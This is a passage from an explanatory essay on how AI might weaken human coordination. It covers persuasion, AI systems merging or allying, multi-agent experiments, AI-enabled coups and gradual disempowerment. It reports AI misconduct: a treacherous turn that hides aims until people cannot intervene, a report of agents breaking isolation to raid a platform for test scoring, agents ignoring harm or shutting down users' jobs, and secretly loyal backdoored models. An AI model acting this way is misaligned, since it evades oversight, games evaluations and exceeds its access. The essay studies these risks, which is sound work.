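Schroeder and colleagues also predict that swarms will tell each community a different story in its own language, producing "segmented realities" that keep the groups from ever agreeing. There is less evidence for this than for faked consensus. A swarm would have to persuade each group and keep it persuaded, so it would face the same limits on attention that Velez and colleagues found. It would also rely on tailored messages, which Argyle and colleagues (2025) found persuaded people little more than a single generic one.

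How much a split in beliefs matters depends on what people are trying to do together. People who disagree about vaccines and the last election can still strike together for higher pay, because they only need to agree about the pay and the plan. But a country can't easily hand over power after an election if half the public believes the declared winner actually lost.

Chatbots could also bring people's beliefs closer together, since hundreds of millions of people now ask questions of the same few chatbots. Bode and Groome report that most chatbot answers about how and when to vote were accurate 92 to 95% of the time, and that six chatbots showed promise in rejecting conspiracy theories about elections. But a single mistake can reach many people. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false accusations from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate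 in Texas (Council on Foreign Relations, *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*), though he still won.

### How people guard against deception

Some cognitive scientists think people aren't as easy to fool as these fears assume. In 2010 Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and five colleagues used the term *epistemic vigilance* for the mental habits that protect people from being misinformed. They argue from evolution that if listeners believed everything, speakers would lie whenever lying benefited them, until listeners did better by ignoring them and talking became pointless. People still talk, so listeners must be able to filter out enough lies to gain from listening on average.

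People filter what they hear by judging both the speaker and the message. They consider whether the speaker knows the subject and means them well. By about age four, children prefer to learn from someone who has been right before. People also compare what they hear with what they already believe, and they tend to reject what doesn't fit unless they trust the speaker or hear a good argument.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier concludes that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible, and that mass propaganda mostly fails unless it tells people what they were already inclined to believe. He gives the example of Nazi radio, which stirred up hatred of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism but seems to have backfired in places without one.

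The 2026 experiments fit part of this account. AI persuaded people by giving them reasons, which is how Sperber and Mercier would expect a stranger to change somebody's mind. But the filters did badly at sorting true reasons from false ones, and few people can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense of having been lied to.

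Vigilance towards the speaker may also work less well against AI. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), everybody talked to an AI, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. Labelling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to put people on guard either. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that such labels made no difference to how persuasive political messages were in an experiment with over 1,500 Americans.

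Faked consensus is even harder to guard against, because people have to judge whether many opinions are independent. Mercier and Olivier Morin reviewed the experiments on this in 2019 and found that people only sometimes take into account that opinions come from a common source.

### What the sceptics got right

Mercier applied this view to AI in 2023. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, answered three common fears.

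Some researchers have argued against three fears about AI and misinformation. The first was that AI would flood the world with misinformation. They replied that plenty already existed and most people saw very little of it, because demand and attention were scarce, not supply. The second was that AI would make misinformation more convincing. They pointed out that forgers had long had Photoshop, and that AI could also help honest journalists. Because reliable news is so much more common, they argued, AI would have to boost misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as reliable news to tip the balance. The third was that AI would tailor misinformation to each person. They answered that tailored political messages had small effects at best. They added that most of their evidence came from rich democracies.

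Their point about quantity has held up well. In *Don’t Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay concluded that AI had not had the outsized effects on the 2024 elections that many had predicted, and the eight-week experiment also suggests that attention is the limiting factor. Their scepticism about tailoring has held up too. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 British participants in which AI models were more persuasive when they used many facts, while personalization made little difference.

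The argument about quality has held up less well because it mostly concerned articles and images, and conversation turned out to be more persuasive. In the same British study, a conversation with AI changed people's views 41 to 52% more than a single written message did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Simon now accepts that AI persuades people well but still doubts that this will change much. By one estimate he cites, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would help a campaign but hardly transform politics.

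In 2023 the three sceptics called the idea that chatbots might befriend many people and then mislead them "entirely speculative" and set it aside. It is less speculative now, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations use AI for two-way text conversations. However, the voters in the eight-week experiment had used their chatbot for a month, and its hidden arguments still barely persuaded them.

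The 2023 article doesn't cover faked consensus, and its argument about attention is weaker in that case, because someone can scroll past a post without reading it and still notice that 50,000 people seem to like it.

### When people believe too little

Even if Mercier is right that people are hard to fool, they also have to believe true messages to act together. Suppose the strike needs 250 of the 400 workers, who have heard so much about fakes that 95% would reject a forged call to strike and half would reject a genuine one. A forged call would fool only 20 workers, but the steward's real call would bring out only 200, and the strike would fail.

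AI may be better at causing this kind of doubt than at creating conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to three weeks, but did not make them more confident when the AI tried to.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even want people to discover their swarms, because discovery makes everyone doubt what they read. Real users would then have to prove that they aren't bots. Warnings can have the same effect, and the 2023 sceptics worried that alarm about AI would reduce trust in accurate news. In *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), experts told CNA after the midterms that the real harm may have been deeper divisions and lost trust, not changed votes. Lost trust is much harder to measure than a shift in votes, and AI is only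 one of its possible causes.

If trust keeps falling, Schroeder and colleagues expect many people to retreat into private groups, and the rest to pay attention mainly to celebrities, politicians and verified accounts. Four hundred workers who know one another would lose little by moving to a private group. Strangers would find it harder to start a movement unless someone famous was willing to call for it.

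## Could AI systems cooperate better than people, or make human cooperation unnecessary?

Even if people could expose every forged message and faked crowd, the four hundred warehouse workers could still lose their strike. This could happen because AI systems work together better than the workers do (outmatched coordination) or because the company can operate without the workers (unneeded cooperation).

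AI systems acting together against people would need secure coordination too, and several writers think they could achieve it more cheaply than people can.

### Copies, inspection and mergers

A company that has trained one AI model can run thousands of copies of it, and copies with the same aims have little reason to conflict. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly whatever people can, could remove a limit on the size of organisations. Human firms stop growing partly because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Managers have to watch employees who have interests of their own, and colleagues hide information from one another. If every worker were a copy of one AI loyal to the chief executive, most of these costs would disappear.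 Dai thinks a country might put its whole economy under one AI, which need not be hostile to people, and outcompete countries that didn't.

Copies of an AI could also share what they learn. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts firms in which ideas spread instantly and in full among millions of copies. A firm could also keep a backup of its best engineer, so it wouldn't have to lose skills the way the Polar Inuit lost their kayaks when the people who could build them died.

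AI systems with different aims might merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers working in the owners' interests. Dai thought merging might suit AI systems much better than it suits companies, because two AIs could create a third to replace them both.

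Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. It is easiest to see for systems with a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. If A and B have the functions U_A and U_B, the merged system would try to maximize

U = wU_A + (1 − w)U_B

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that A and B agree on. If A is stronger, it can insist on a larger *w*. A treaty between A and B lasts only while both have reason to keep it. Once they have handed everything to the merged system, neither is left with the means to cheat.

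Before that, each would have to check that the new system had the agreed function. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes the popular answer that AI systems could inspect one another's code, whereas people can't read one another's minds. But today's models don't contain a utility function that anybody could look up. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody fully understands, and the post assumes that much more advanced systems would work out how to state their own aims precisely. Engineers sometimes combine two models by blending their numbers, but there is little reason to think the result would faithfully pursue the aims of both.

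The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live among far more capable robots the way pensioners live in a foreign country, safe as long as the robots respected property law. He hoped the robots would need the same law to keep the peace among themselves. Dai replied that merged systems wouldn't need it. Dai also saw a problem for safety research. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so the safer systems might be left out of the most powerful alliances.

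### Winning by numbers

In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could be dangerous without merging or having superhuman intelligence. He assumes only that they can do whatever a person can do from a computer. The danger comes from their numbers. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the computers used to train one could then run many copies.

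Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that would bring such an AI fairly soon, around 2036. He supposed that training it would take 10^30 calculations and that one copy would need 10^14 calculations per second. The computing that went into training could then run the model for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

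Because people could still switch off the servers, Karnofsky expected hostile AI systems to behave well until they had some servers out of human reach, perhaps by persuading, paying or threatening people into renting them. He compared these systems to a population that avoids doomed attacks on its government until it sees a chance to win together. He argued that rivalry between AI companies wouldn't protect anyone, because if all the AI systems coordinated, the outcome would depend on their total strength compared with that of humans.

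Karnofsky addresses how the AI systems would coordinate only in a footnote, which mentions that they could open email accounts and write to one another. But sending emails is easier than committing to a revolt, because a system that joins a failed one gets shut down. Each system therefore has the same reason to hesitate that Ana and Ben have.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations, a two-thousandth of the figure Karnofsky used in 2022. If running each copy took as many calculations as he assumed, that much computing would support only about 160,000 copies for a year. But the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a training run would reach 10^30 calculations around 2030, several years before Karnofsky's date. The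 capacity to run AI agents has also grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Nobody knows how much computing a copy would need, though. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) estimate in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-level copies in 2030. The range is wide because estimates of the human brain's computing power vary by a factor of 10,000. If a copy needed 10^17 calculations per second, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would fall to 300,000.

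### Would people see it coming?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, replied that arguments like Karnofsky's assume AI systems will suddenly coordinate perfectly. Barnett expects their coordination to improve gradually. AI systems would then combine into larger blocs gradually too, and people would notice the harm while it was still small and could pull back. Barnett also doubts that AI systems would form one side, since different companies train different models, and even copies of one model might each act in their own interest. And because war is wasteful and risky, a powerful AI would usually do better by trading with people under a shared system of law. Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

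Readers raised two good objections. One pointed out that people noticed climate change decades ago and have still found it hard to stop. Another thought that AI systems might gain only a temporary advantage, because people would be using AI to learn how to control AI. The AI systems would then have to strike quickly, and it is hard to negotiate a large transfer of power in a few years. Barnett accepted the second objection as a real problem and found it more convincing than the usual arguments for a sudden takeover.

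Barnett's reply also allows that humans could lose their dominance, though peacefully. He expects people to keep their legal rights and much of their wealth while AI systems trade and compromise around them, even if people become fairly powerless by comparison.

Events in 2026 support the gradual part of Barnett's view more than the visible part. The evaluation group METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how a test was scored. This was far from a plot against humanity, and people did find out. But the joint attack went on for days, and isolating the agents was one of the measures that should have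 prevented it.

### Would AI systems with different goals side together?

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that people would fail if they tried to play AI systems off against each other. Some people hope to do this because AI systems that don't share human goals may not share one another's either. The paper imagines a tribe just discovered by two rival colonial powers. A clever member of the tribe offers each power help against the other. The powers hate each other much more than they dislike the tribe, but they talk to each other far more often and understand each other far better. They bargain many times between meetings with the tribe, and each round gives them another chance to find a deal at the tribe's expense. AI systems that exchange messages in milliseconds would have a similar advantage over people, who might need a week to agree on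 an offer.

A commenter on the post gave the opposite reading of history. In the Second World War, countries that cared at least partly about their citizens formed one alliance, while the Axis powers allied mostly out of necessity. AI systems that partly share human values might similarly ally with people, and the rest would be unreliable allies to one another.

In another exchange, one writer noted that a single informer can expose a conspiracy. People can offer an informer a reward and back the offer with courts and contracts. Conspirators who plan to break the law can't rely on courts or contracts, and revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win. The other side answered that people might never offer enough, and that once AI systems are much cleverer than people, nobody may be able to judge which of them is telling the truth. The first writer conceded that people might well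 fail to make deals that would save them.

The argument that informers would expose an AI conspiracy seems strongest while people can still check an accusation, for example by finding the conspirators' messages. It is weaker when the conspirators are copies of one model. Among a hundred human conspirators, somebody may well have a change of heart. A hundred copies given the same information would tend to make the same choice, so either many would inform or none would.

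### How well do AI agents work together now?

Two sets of experiments in 2026 found that groups of AI agents often do worse than a single agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job either to a single agent or to a team of agents with one manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same model from Anthropic, and the researchers repeated the test with five models.

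One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching enough cases would bring the average to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between meeting the safety target and staying within budget.

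With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. With two other models the gap was about 35 points, and with the two least capable it was 5 points or less. When the agents instead had to recommend news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So nobody could have predicted how a team would behave from how capable its members were.

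Srinivasan and colleagues call the main cause *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer handled its own part, and often nobody tested the finished program. Agents that noticed patients had been missed were more likely than a lone agent to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on sepsis, and differences in how often agents tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results of the news job less well. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what a safe program had to do.

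These teams could still cooperate. They did worse on one goal and better on the other, because a program that treats fewer patients also saves money. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that teams of agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned. If AI teams become good at getting things done while none of their members checks for harm, the people who depend on them will have little reason to feel reassured.

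*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people. In 77 scenarios, several users wanted more of something than was available, such as computing time or doctor's appointments. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

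| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for approving code | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% |

Larger teams did worse at sharing the computing budget, partly because many agents never did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents using some other models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run.

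Talking didn't always help either. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when the agents had only shared notes and the calendar, but 69.5% when they could also message one another. In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders for food or travel, and one user had a special request. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but saw it in time in only 47 to 67% of cases. Like the two generals, the senders couldn't assume that a message had arrived. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked each agent from ordering until it had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.

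Neither study compared AI agents with people, so neither shows which coordinate better. Paliskara and colleagues found that one agent serving everybody usually did better than several agents bargaining. This fits Dai's argument, but only loosely, since nobody merged two AI systems with aims of their own. The bargaining agents' failures may also not last, because they look easy to fix with better instructions. At the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent.

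*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compared AI agents directly with people, and the people did better. Given the same warning, AI agents kept avoiding the emptier road, while people spread out. Of 240 people, 129 had an average journey of under an hour, and no AI agent did. The effect was strongest in one family of models. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar problem with nine agents choosing between two services, who left some capacity unused. They did better when each received a different random number to base its choice on, but not when all nine received the same number.

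So being alike makes coordination harder when agents need to do different things, as on a road, but easier when they all need to do the same thing at the same moment, as in a strike or a revolt. The traffic experiment tested the first kind of coordination, where copies do worst, which limits how reassuring its result is.

### Ruling without helpers

The danger of making human cooperation unnecessary doesn't depend on AI systems having goals of their own. Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought start from the fact that even dictators depend on people who can refuse to obey. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official obeyed, but the episode caused an outcry, and Nixon left office the following year.

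Singh's cases show that a coup may need only a few active helpers if the rest of the army stands aside. If AI systems could replace the helpers and overpower anyone who objected, a would-be ruler wouldn't have to recruit helpers or persuade the rest of the army to stand aside.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make this possible.

With *singular loyalty*, AI systems replace people in the army or government and openly obey one person. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A president might argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. The robots' makers might train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which takes priority. In a crisis, the government might deploy them before anyone had examined this closely.

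AI systems with a *secret loyalty* appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else. The head of an AI company could order the systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after. Eventually the army might buy robots that passed every test and still answered to the head of the company. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, building in such a loyalty would have taken so much technical work that other employees would probably have noticed, but once AI does the research, there may be no employees in a position to notice.

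With *exclusive access*, a few people have far better AI than everyone else. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson thinks there is a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. A lead of a few months could then be enormous. The people with that lead could use their AI to hack the army's robots, or to design and build weapons in secret without workers who might reveal the work.

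In one scenario, which requires no robots, most officers in an army have come to rely on the same AI adviser. Coup plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Earlier plotters had to capture a radio station to do that. The AI adviser might work even better, since each officer trusts it and knows that the others are consulting it too.

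The new ruler could then replace the remaining human supporters, including any who might organize the next coup. With AI doing the work, strikes would have little effect and the state would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

The case is weakest where it relies on robot armies, which need machines that can fully replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues say AI in 2025 was nowhere near good enough for this, but they expected that it plausibly could be within five or ten years. But a coup might not need a fully automated army, since a few battalions have often been enough in past coups. The scenarios also become much less likely if several rival groups have equally good AI, because they could use it to stop one another.

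### Can anything replace the power to refuse?

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law, refuse to help with coups, and never put hidden loyalties into other systems. They also want several officials to have to approve important orders to military AI, so that no single person could command enough of it to seize power.

Rules like these are useless if someone can secretly train a model to ignore them. AI companies should therefore protect their models even from their own executives, keep records of how people use them, and let independent auditors search for hidden aims. The auditors would need to see how a company had trained its model. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden aim in a model. Auditors who could see the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Companies should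 also share their most capable systems with other companies, oversight bodies and different branches of government.

A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues answer that doing so would alert other powerful people, who have their own reasons to object. They also think many would-be rulers are opportunists who might never plan a coup unless an easy chance of success came up.

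A harder problem is that the safeguards require machines that sometimes disobey. Today's military AI follows instructions, and people are responsible for making sure those instructions are legal. Commanders may not trust an AI to judge legality itself, and they would have some reason not to, since a robot army that can refuse an unlawful order from a president can also refuse a lawful one by mistake. If its judgement is bad enough, people will have prevented a human coup by giving AI the final say.

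Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments use AI from several independent companies to develop military systems, so that a loyalty hidden in one company's AI couldn't spread through the whole army. This protects people only if AI systems from different companies wouldn't side with one another, and if the companies haven't all used the same leading AI to design their products.

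## How do researchers compare a slow loss of influence with a sudden takeover?

A ruling group can lose power in a day, as a government does in a coup, or over generations, as the English landed aristocracy lost it to industrialists. Researchers who study existential risks, which threaten to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, have written mostly about AI taking power quickly, but more of them now argue that people could lose it slowly. AI systems have to overcome people's ability to act together in a sudden takeover, whereas in a slow loss people might keep that ability for decades while achieving less and less with it.

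### The sudden takeover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of a sudden takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI whose goals conflict with people's would behave well while it was weak, since people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. It would turn on them only once they could no longer stop it, which Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*. Money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so an AI might try to get them even if it didn't hate anyone.

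The AI would hide its plans because people who knew of them could act together. Engineers could cut the power, banks could freeze accounts, and governments could warn one another. For the same reason, the AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario wait until they have servers out of human reach. Forged orders and fake news would help an AI confuse the response, but they would be a means of takeover, not its cause.

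Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, put rough personal probabilities on the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened, all by 2070:

1. People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
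4. Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, and AI has since advanced so fast that the first figure looks low.

Human coordination matters most at the fifth step. Carlsmith's 40% estimate for this step implies that people would probably contain the AI systems even after they had caused a trillion dollars of damage. If people could no longer respond together and the estimate rose to 80%, the overall probability would double, but it would still depend on AI systems seeking power.

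### Does AI gaining power mean people losing it?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) points out that most of this debate is about whether AI could gain a great deal of power. Whether people would then lose theirs is a separate question, and the answer depends on what losing power means. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss.

- *Domination* means that AI systems use illegitimate power over people to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. The word "illegitimate" matters, because a basketball coach has power over a team without disempowering it, if the players consent and the coach works for their good.
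- *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example by finding food, shelter and friends.
- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

People could suffer one of these without the others. If AI systems fed everybody, gave no orders and made all the major decisions, people would be disenfranchised but still able to live well. Disenfranchisement comes closest to the loss of human dominance. In a footnote, Bales connects it to losing what philosophers call *power-with*, the ability to act with others towards shared ends. Secure coordination is a large part of that ability.

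Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to gain an extreme amount of power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. Bales guesses that AI systems won't seek power without limit, partly because people will act to reduce the danger.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI ever tried to seize power. The idea has older roots. Bostrom wrote in 2002 about humanity's values slowly eroding, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in 2019. Kulveit and colleagues set out the argument in six claims:

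1. Economies, states and other large systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems serving them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively and so do more harm.
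5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes in ways that matter.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *explicit* influence, which people exert deliberately, from *implicit* influence, which comes from being needed. For example, most people in rich countries can buy coffee without voting for it, because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it. The buyers have money mainly because their own work is useful to somebody else. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

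Workers at the warehouse exert explicit influence when they strike. But even if they never strike, the company has to pay enough and keep the building safe enough for people to keep turning up. If machines did the work, the company would have to do neither. People easily overlook this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it.

#### The economy

Companies would have good reasons to replace people with AI. AI doesn't sleep, costs little to copy, and has no right to a minimum wage. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would leave companies with fewer human workers to hire.

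Wages may be a poor warning sign, because a worker's pay could rise for ten years until shortly before AI takes the job. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

The loss could be relative or absolute. In a relative loss, people might be richer than they are today, perhaps from owning stock or receiving government payments, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In an absolute loss, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggled to afford necessities.

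#### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues borrow the theory of cultural evolution, which Boyd and Richerson used to explain how people build up know-how. Ideas spread from person to person, and some harm the people who hold them. So far the harm has been limited, because a community ruined by an idea can't keep spreading it. If AI systems can create and pass on ideas by themselves, even an idea disastrous for people could keep spreading.

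A small example appeared in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

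Human culture could also flourish and still lose influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors did, yet their cultures have little influence on how the surrounding states develop.

#### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that harms their families risks losing their support. AI could replace these soldiers and officers, as it does in the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, but in a slow loss of influence no one has to plan a coup. Each ministry would automate because AI was cheaper and more reliable, or because a rival country had done so.

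The main historical evidence comes from *rentier states*, which get much of their revenue from sources such as oil. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to give them less say. Taxes on AI companies might have the same effect. Oil money doesn't always weaken democracy, since Norway has a great deal of it and has stayed democratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens to work, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed them for almost nothing.

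### Why one system can't simply correct another

Voters might use the state to control the economy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can also run against people's interests. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers with AI could pay for campaigns against any law that would slow this.

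Attempts to fix one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If the government restricts AI-made media to protect culture, it gains power over what citizens read. If voters get more direct power over the government, AI-made media may influence it by shaping what they want.

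This is the most original part of the argument and the hardest to test. Kulveit and colleagues show that such effects are possible, but they don't estimate how strong they would be. The same connections could also help people, as they did when voters and courts eventually turned against the tobacco companies.

### Where coordination comes in

In Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people lose influence, AI could undermine coordination in two ways. It may give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for people to organize and so to resist being replaced. AI surveillance may also let a government predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on anyone, so people would lose revolt, which has always been their last resort.

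In both cases, humans lose influence mainly because their cooperation is no longer needed, and weakened coordination makes the loss worse. Even perfectly secure messages wouldn't help workers whom no company needed. If AI ruined people's communications but couldn't do their jobs, companies and governments would still need them and would have to keep them fed, trained and reasonably willing to work.

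Coordination matters again when people try to stop the process. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't, so the limits work well only if many countries adopt them. Two rival companies face the same problem. They can sign and encrypt every message to each other and still both automate, because neither trusts the other to hold back. They lack only the last of the five conditions for secure coordination, that those who promise to act mean it, so better protection against forgery wouldn't help them.

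### Small harms that add up

Damaged trust is more central to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of slow loss. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. These harms include manipulation, the erosion of trust, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of people's rights.

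Suppose a cyberattack cuts off the electricity across a region. In a society where people trust official messages, most would follow instructions about where to find water and which roads to leave clear. If people had instead spent ten years learning to doubt every message, many would ignore the instructions or follow fake ones. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that a society may keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to get them where they are needed, which makes a crisis harder to contain.

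Kasirzadeh's account therefore resembles weakened coordination more than Kulveit and colleagues' does. But it ends in a collapse that would leave people poorer without putting AI in charge. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that might look prosperous and orderly throughout.

### What would count as losing control?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and to achieve them reliably. To have control, a person or group must be able to choose and change its goals, notice and respond to events, cope with obstacles, and keep its parts working towards the same end. The paper applies this test to individuals, organised groups and humanity.

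For individuals, the paper cites an experiment in which people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. For groups, it cites Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. Klarna cut back on hiring, found that service quality had fallen, and began recruiting again. For humanity, the paper points to dependence on a few suppliers. Three companies provided an estimated 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in late 2025, so one fault could affect thousands of organisations at once.

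People can also lose control without AI gaining any. A court overwhelmed by fake evidence can no longer do its job, even though no AI has replaced the judge. This fits weakened coordination well, but the test is so broad that even missing a train counts as a loss of control. Human dominance depends on whether people can regain control, as Klarna did.

Sienicki and Sienicki, who require that every realistic means of recovery has gone before they call disempowerment permanent, add that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. They also show how an estimate of AI risk can leave out slow loss by mistake. Let *E* be a permanent loss, whether through extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let *Q* be the chance of avoiding any permanent loss if that catastrophe happens. Then

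P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The researchers give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and people have an 80% chance (*Q*) of avoiding permanent loss after it, the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe is 2%. If there is also a 3% chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe, the total risk is 5%, and looking only at catastrophes would miss more than half of it. If poor coordination lowered *Q* to 60%, the risk through catastrophe would double to 4%.

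The two parts don't match "sudden" and "slow" exactly. The harms Kasirzadeh describes build up slowly but end in a catastrophe, so they belong in the first part. A bloodless takeover could be quick and still belong in the second part.

### What 1.5 million conversations can tell us

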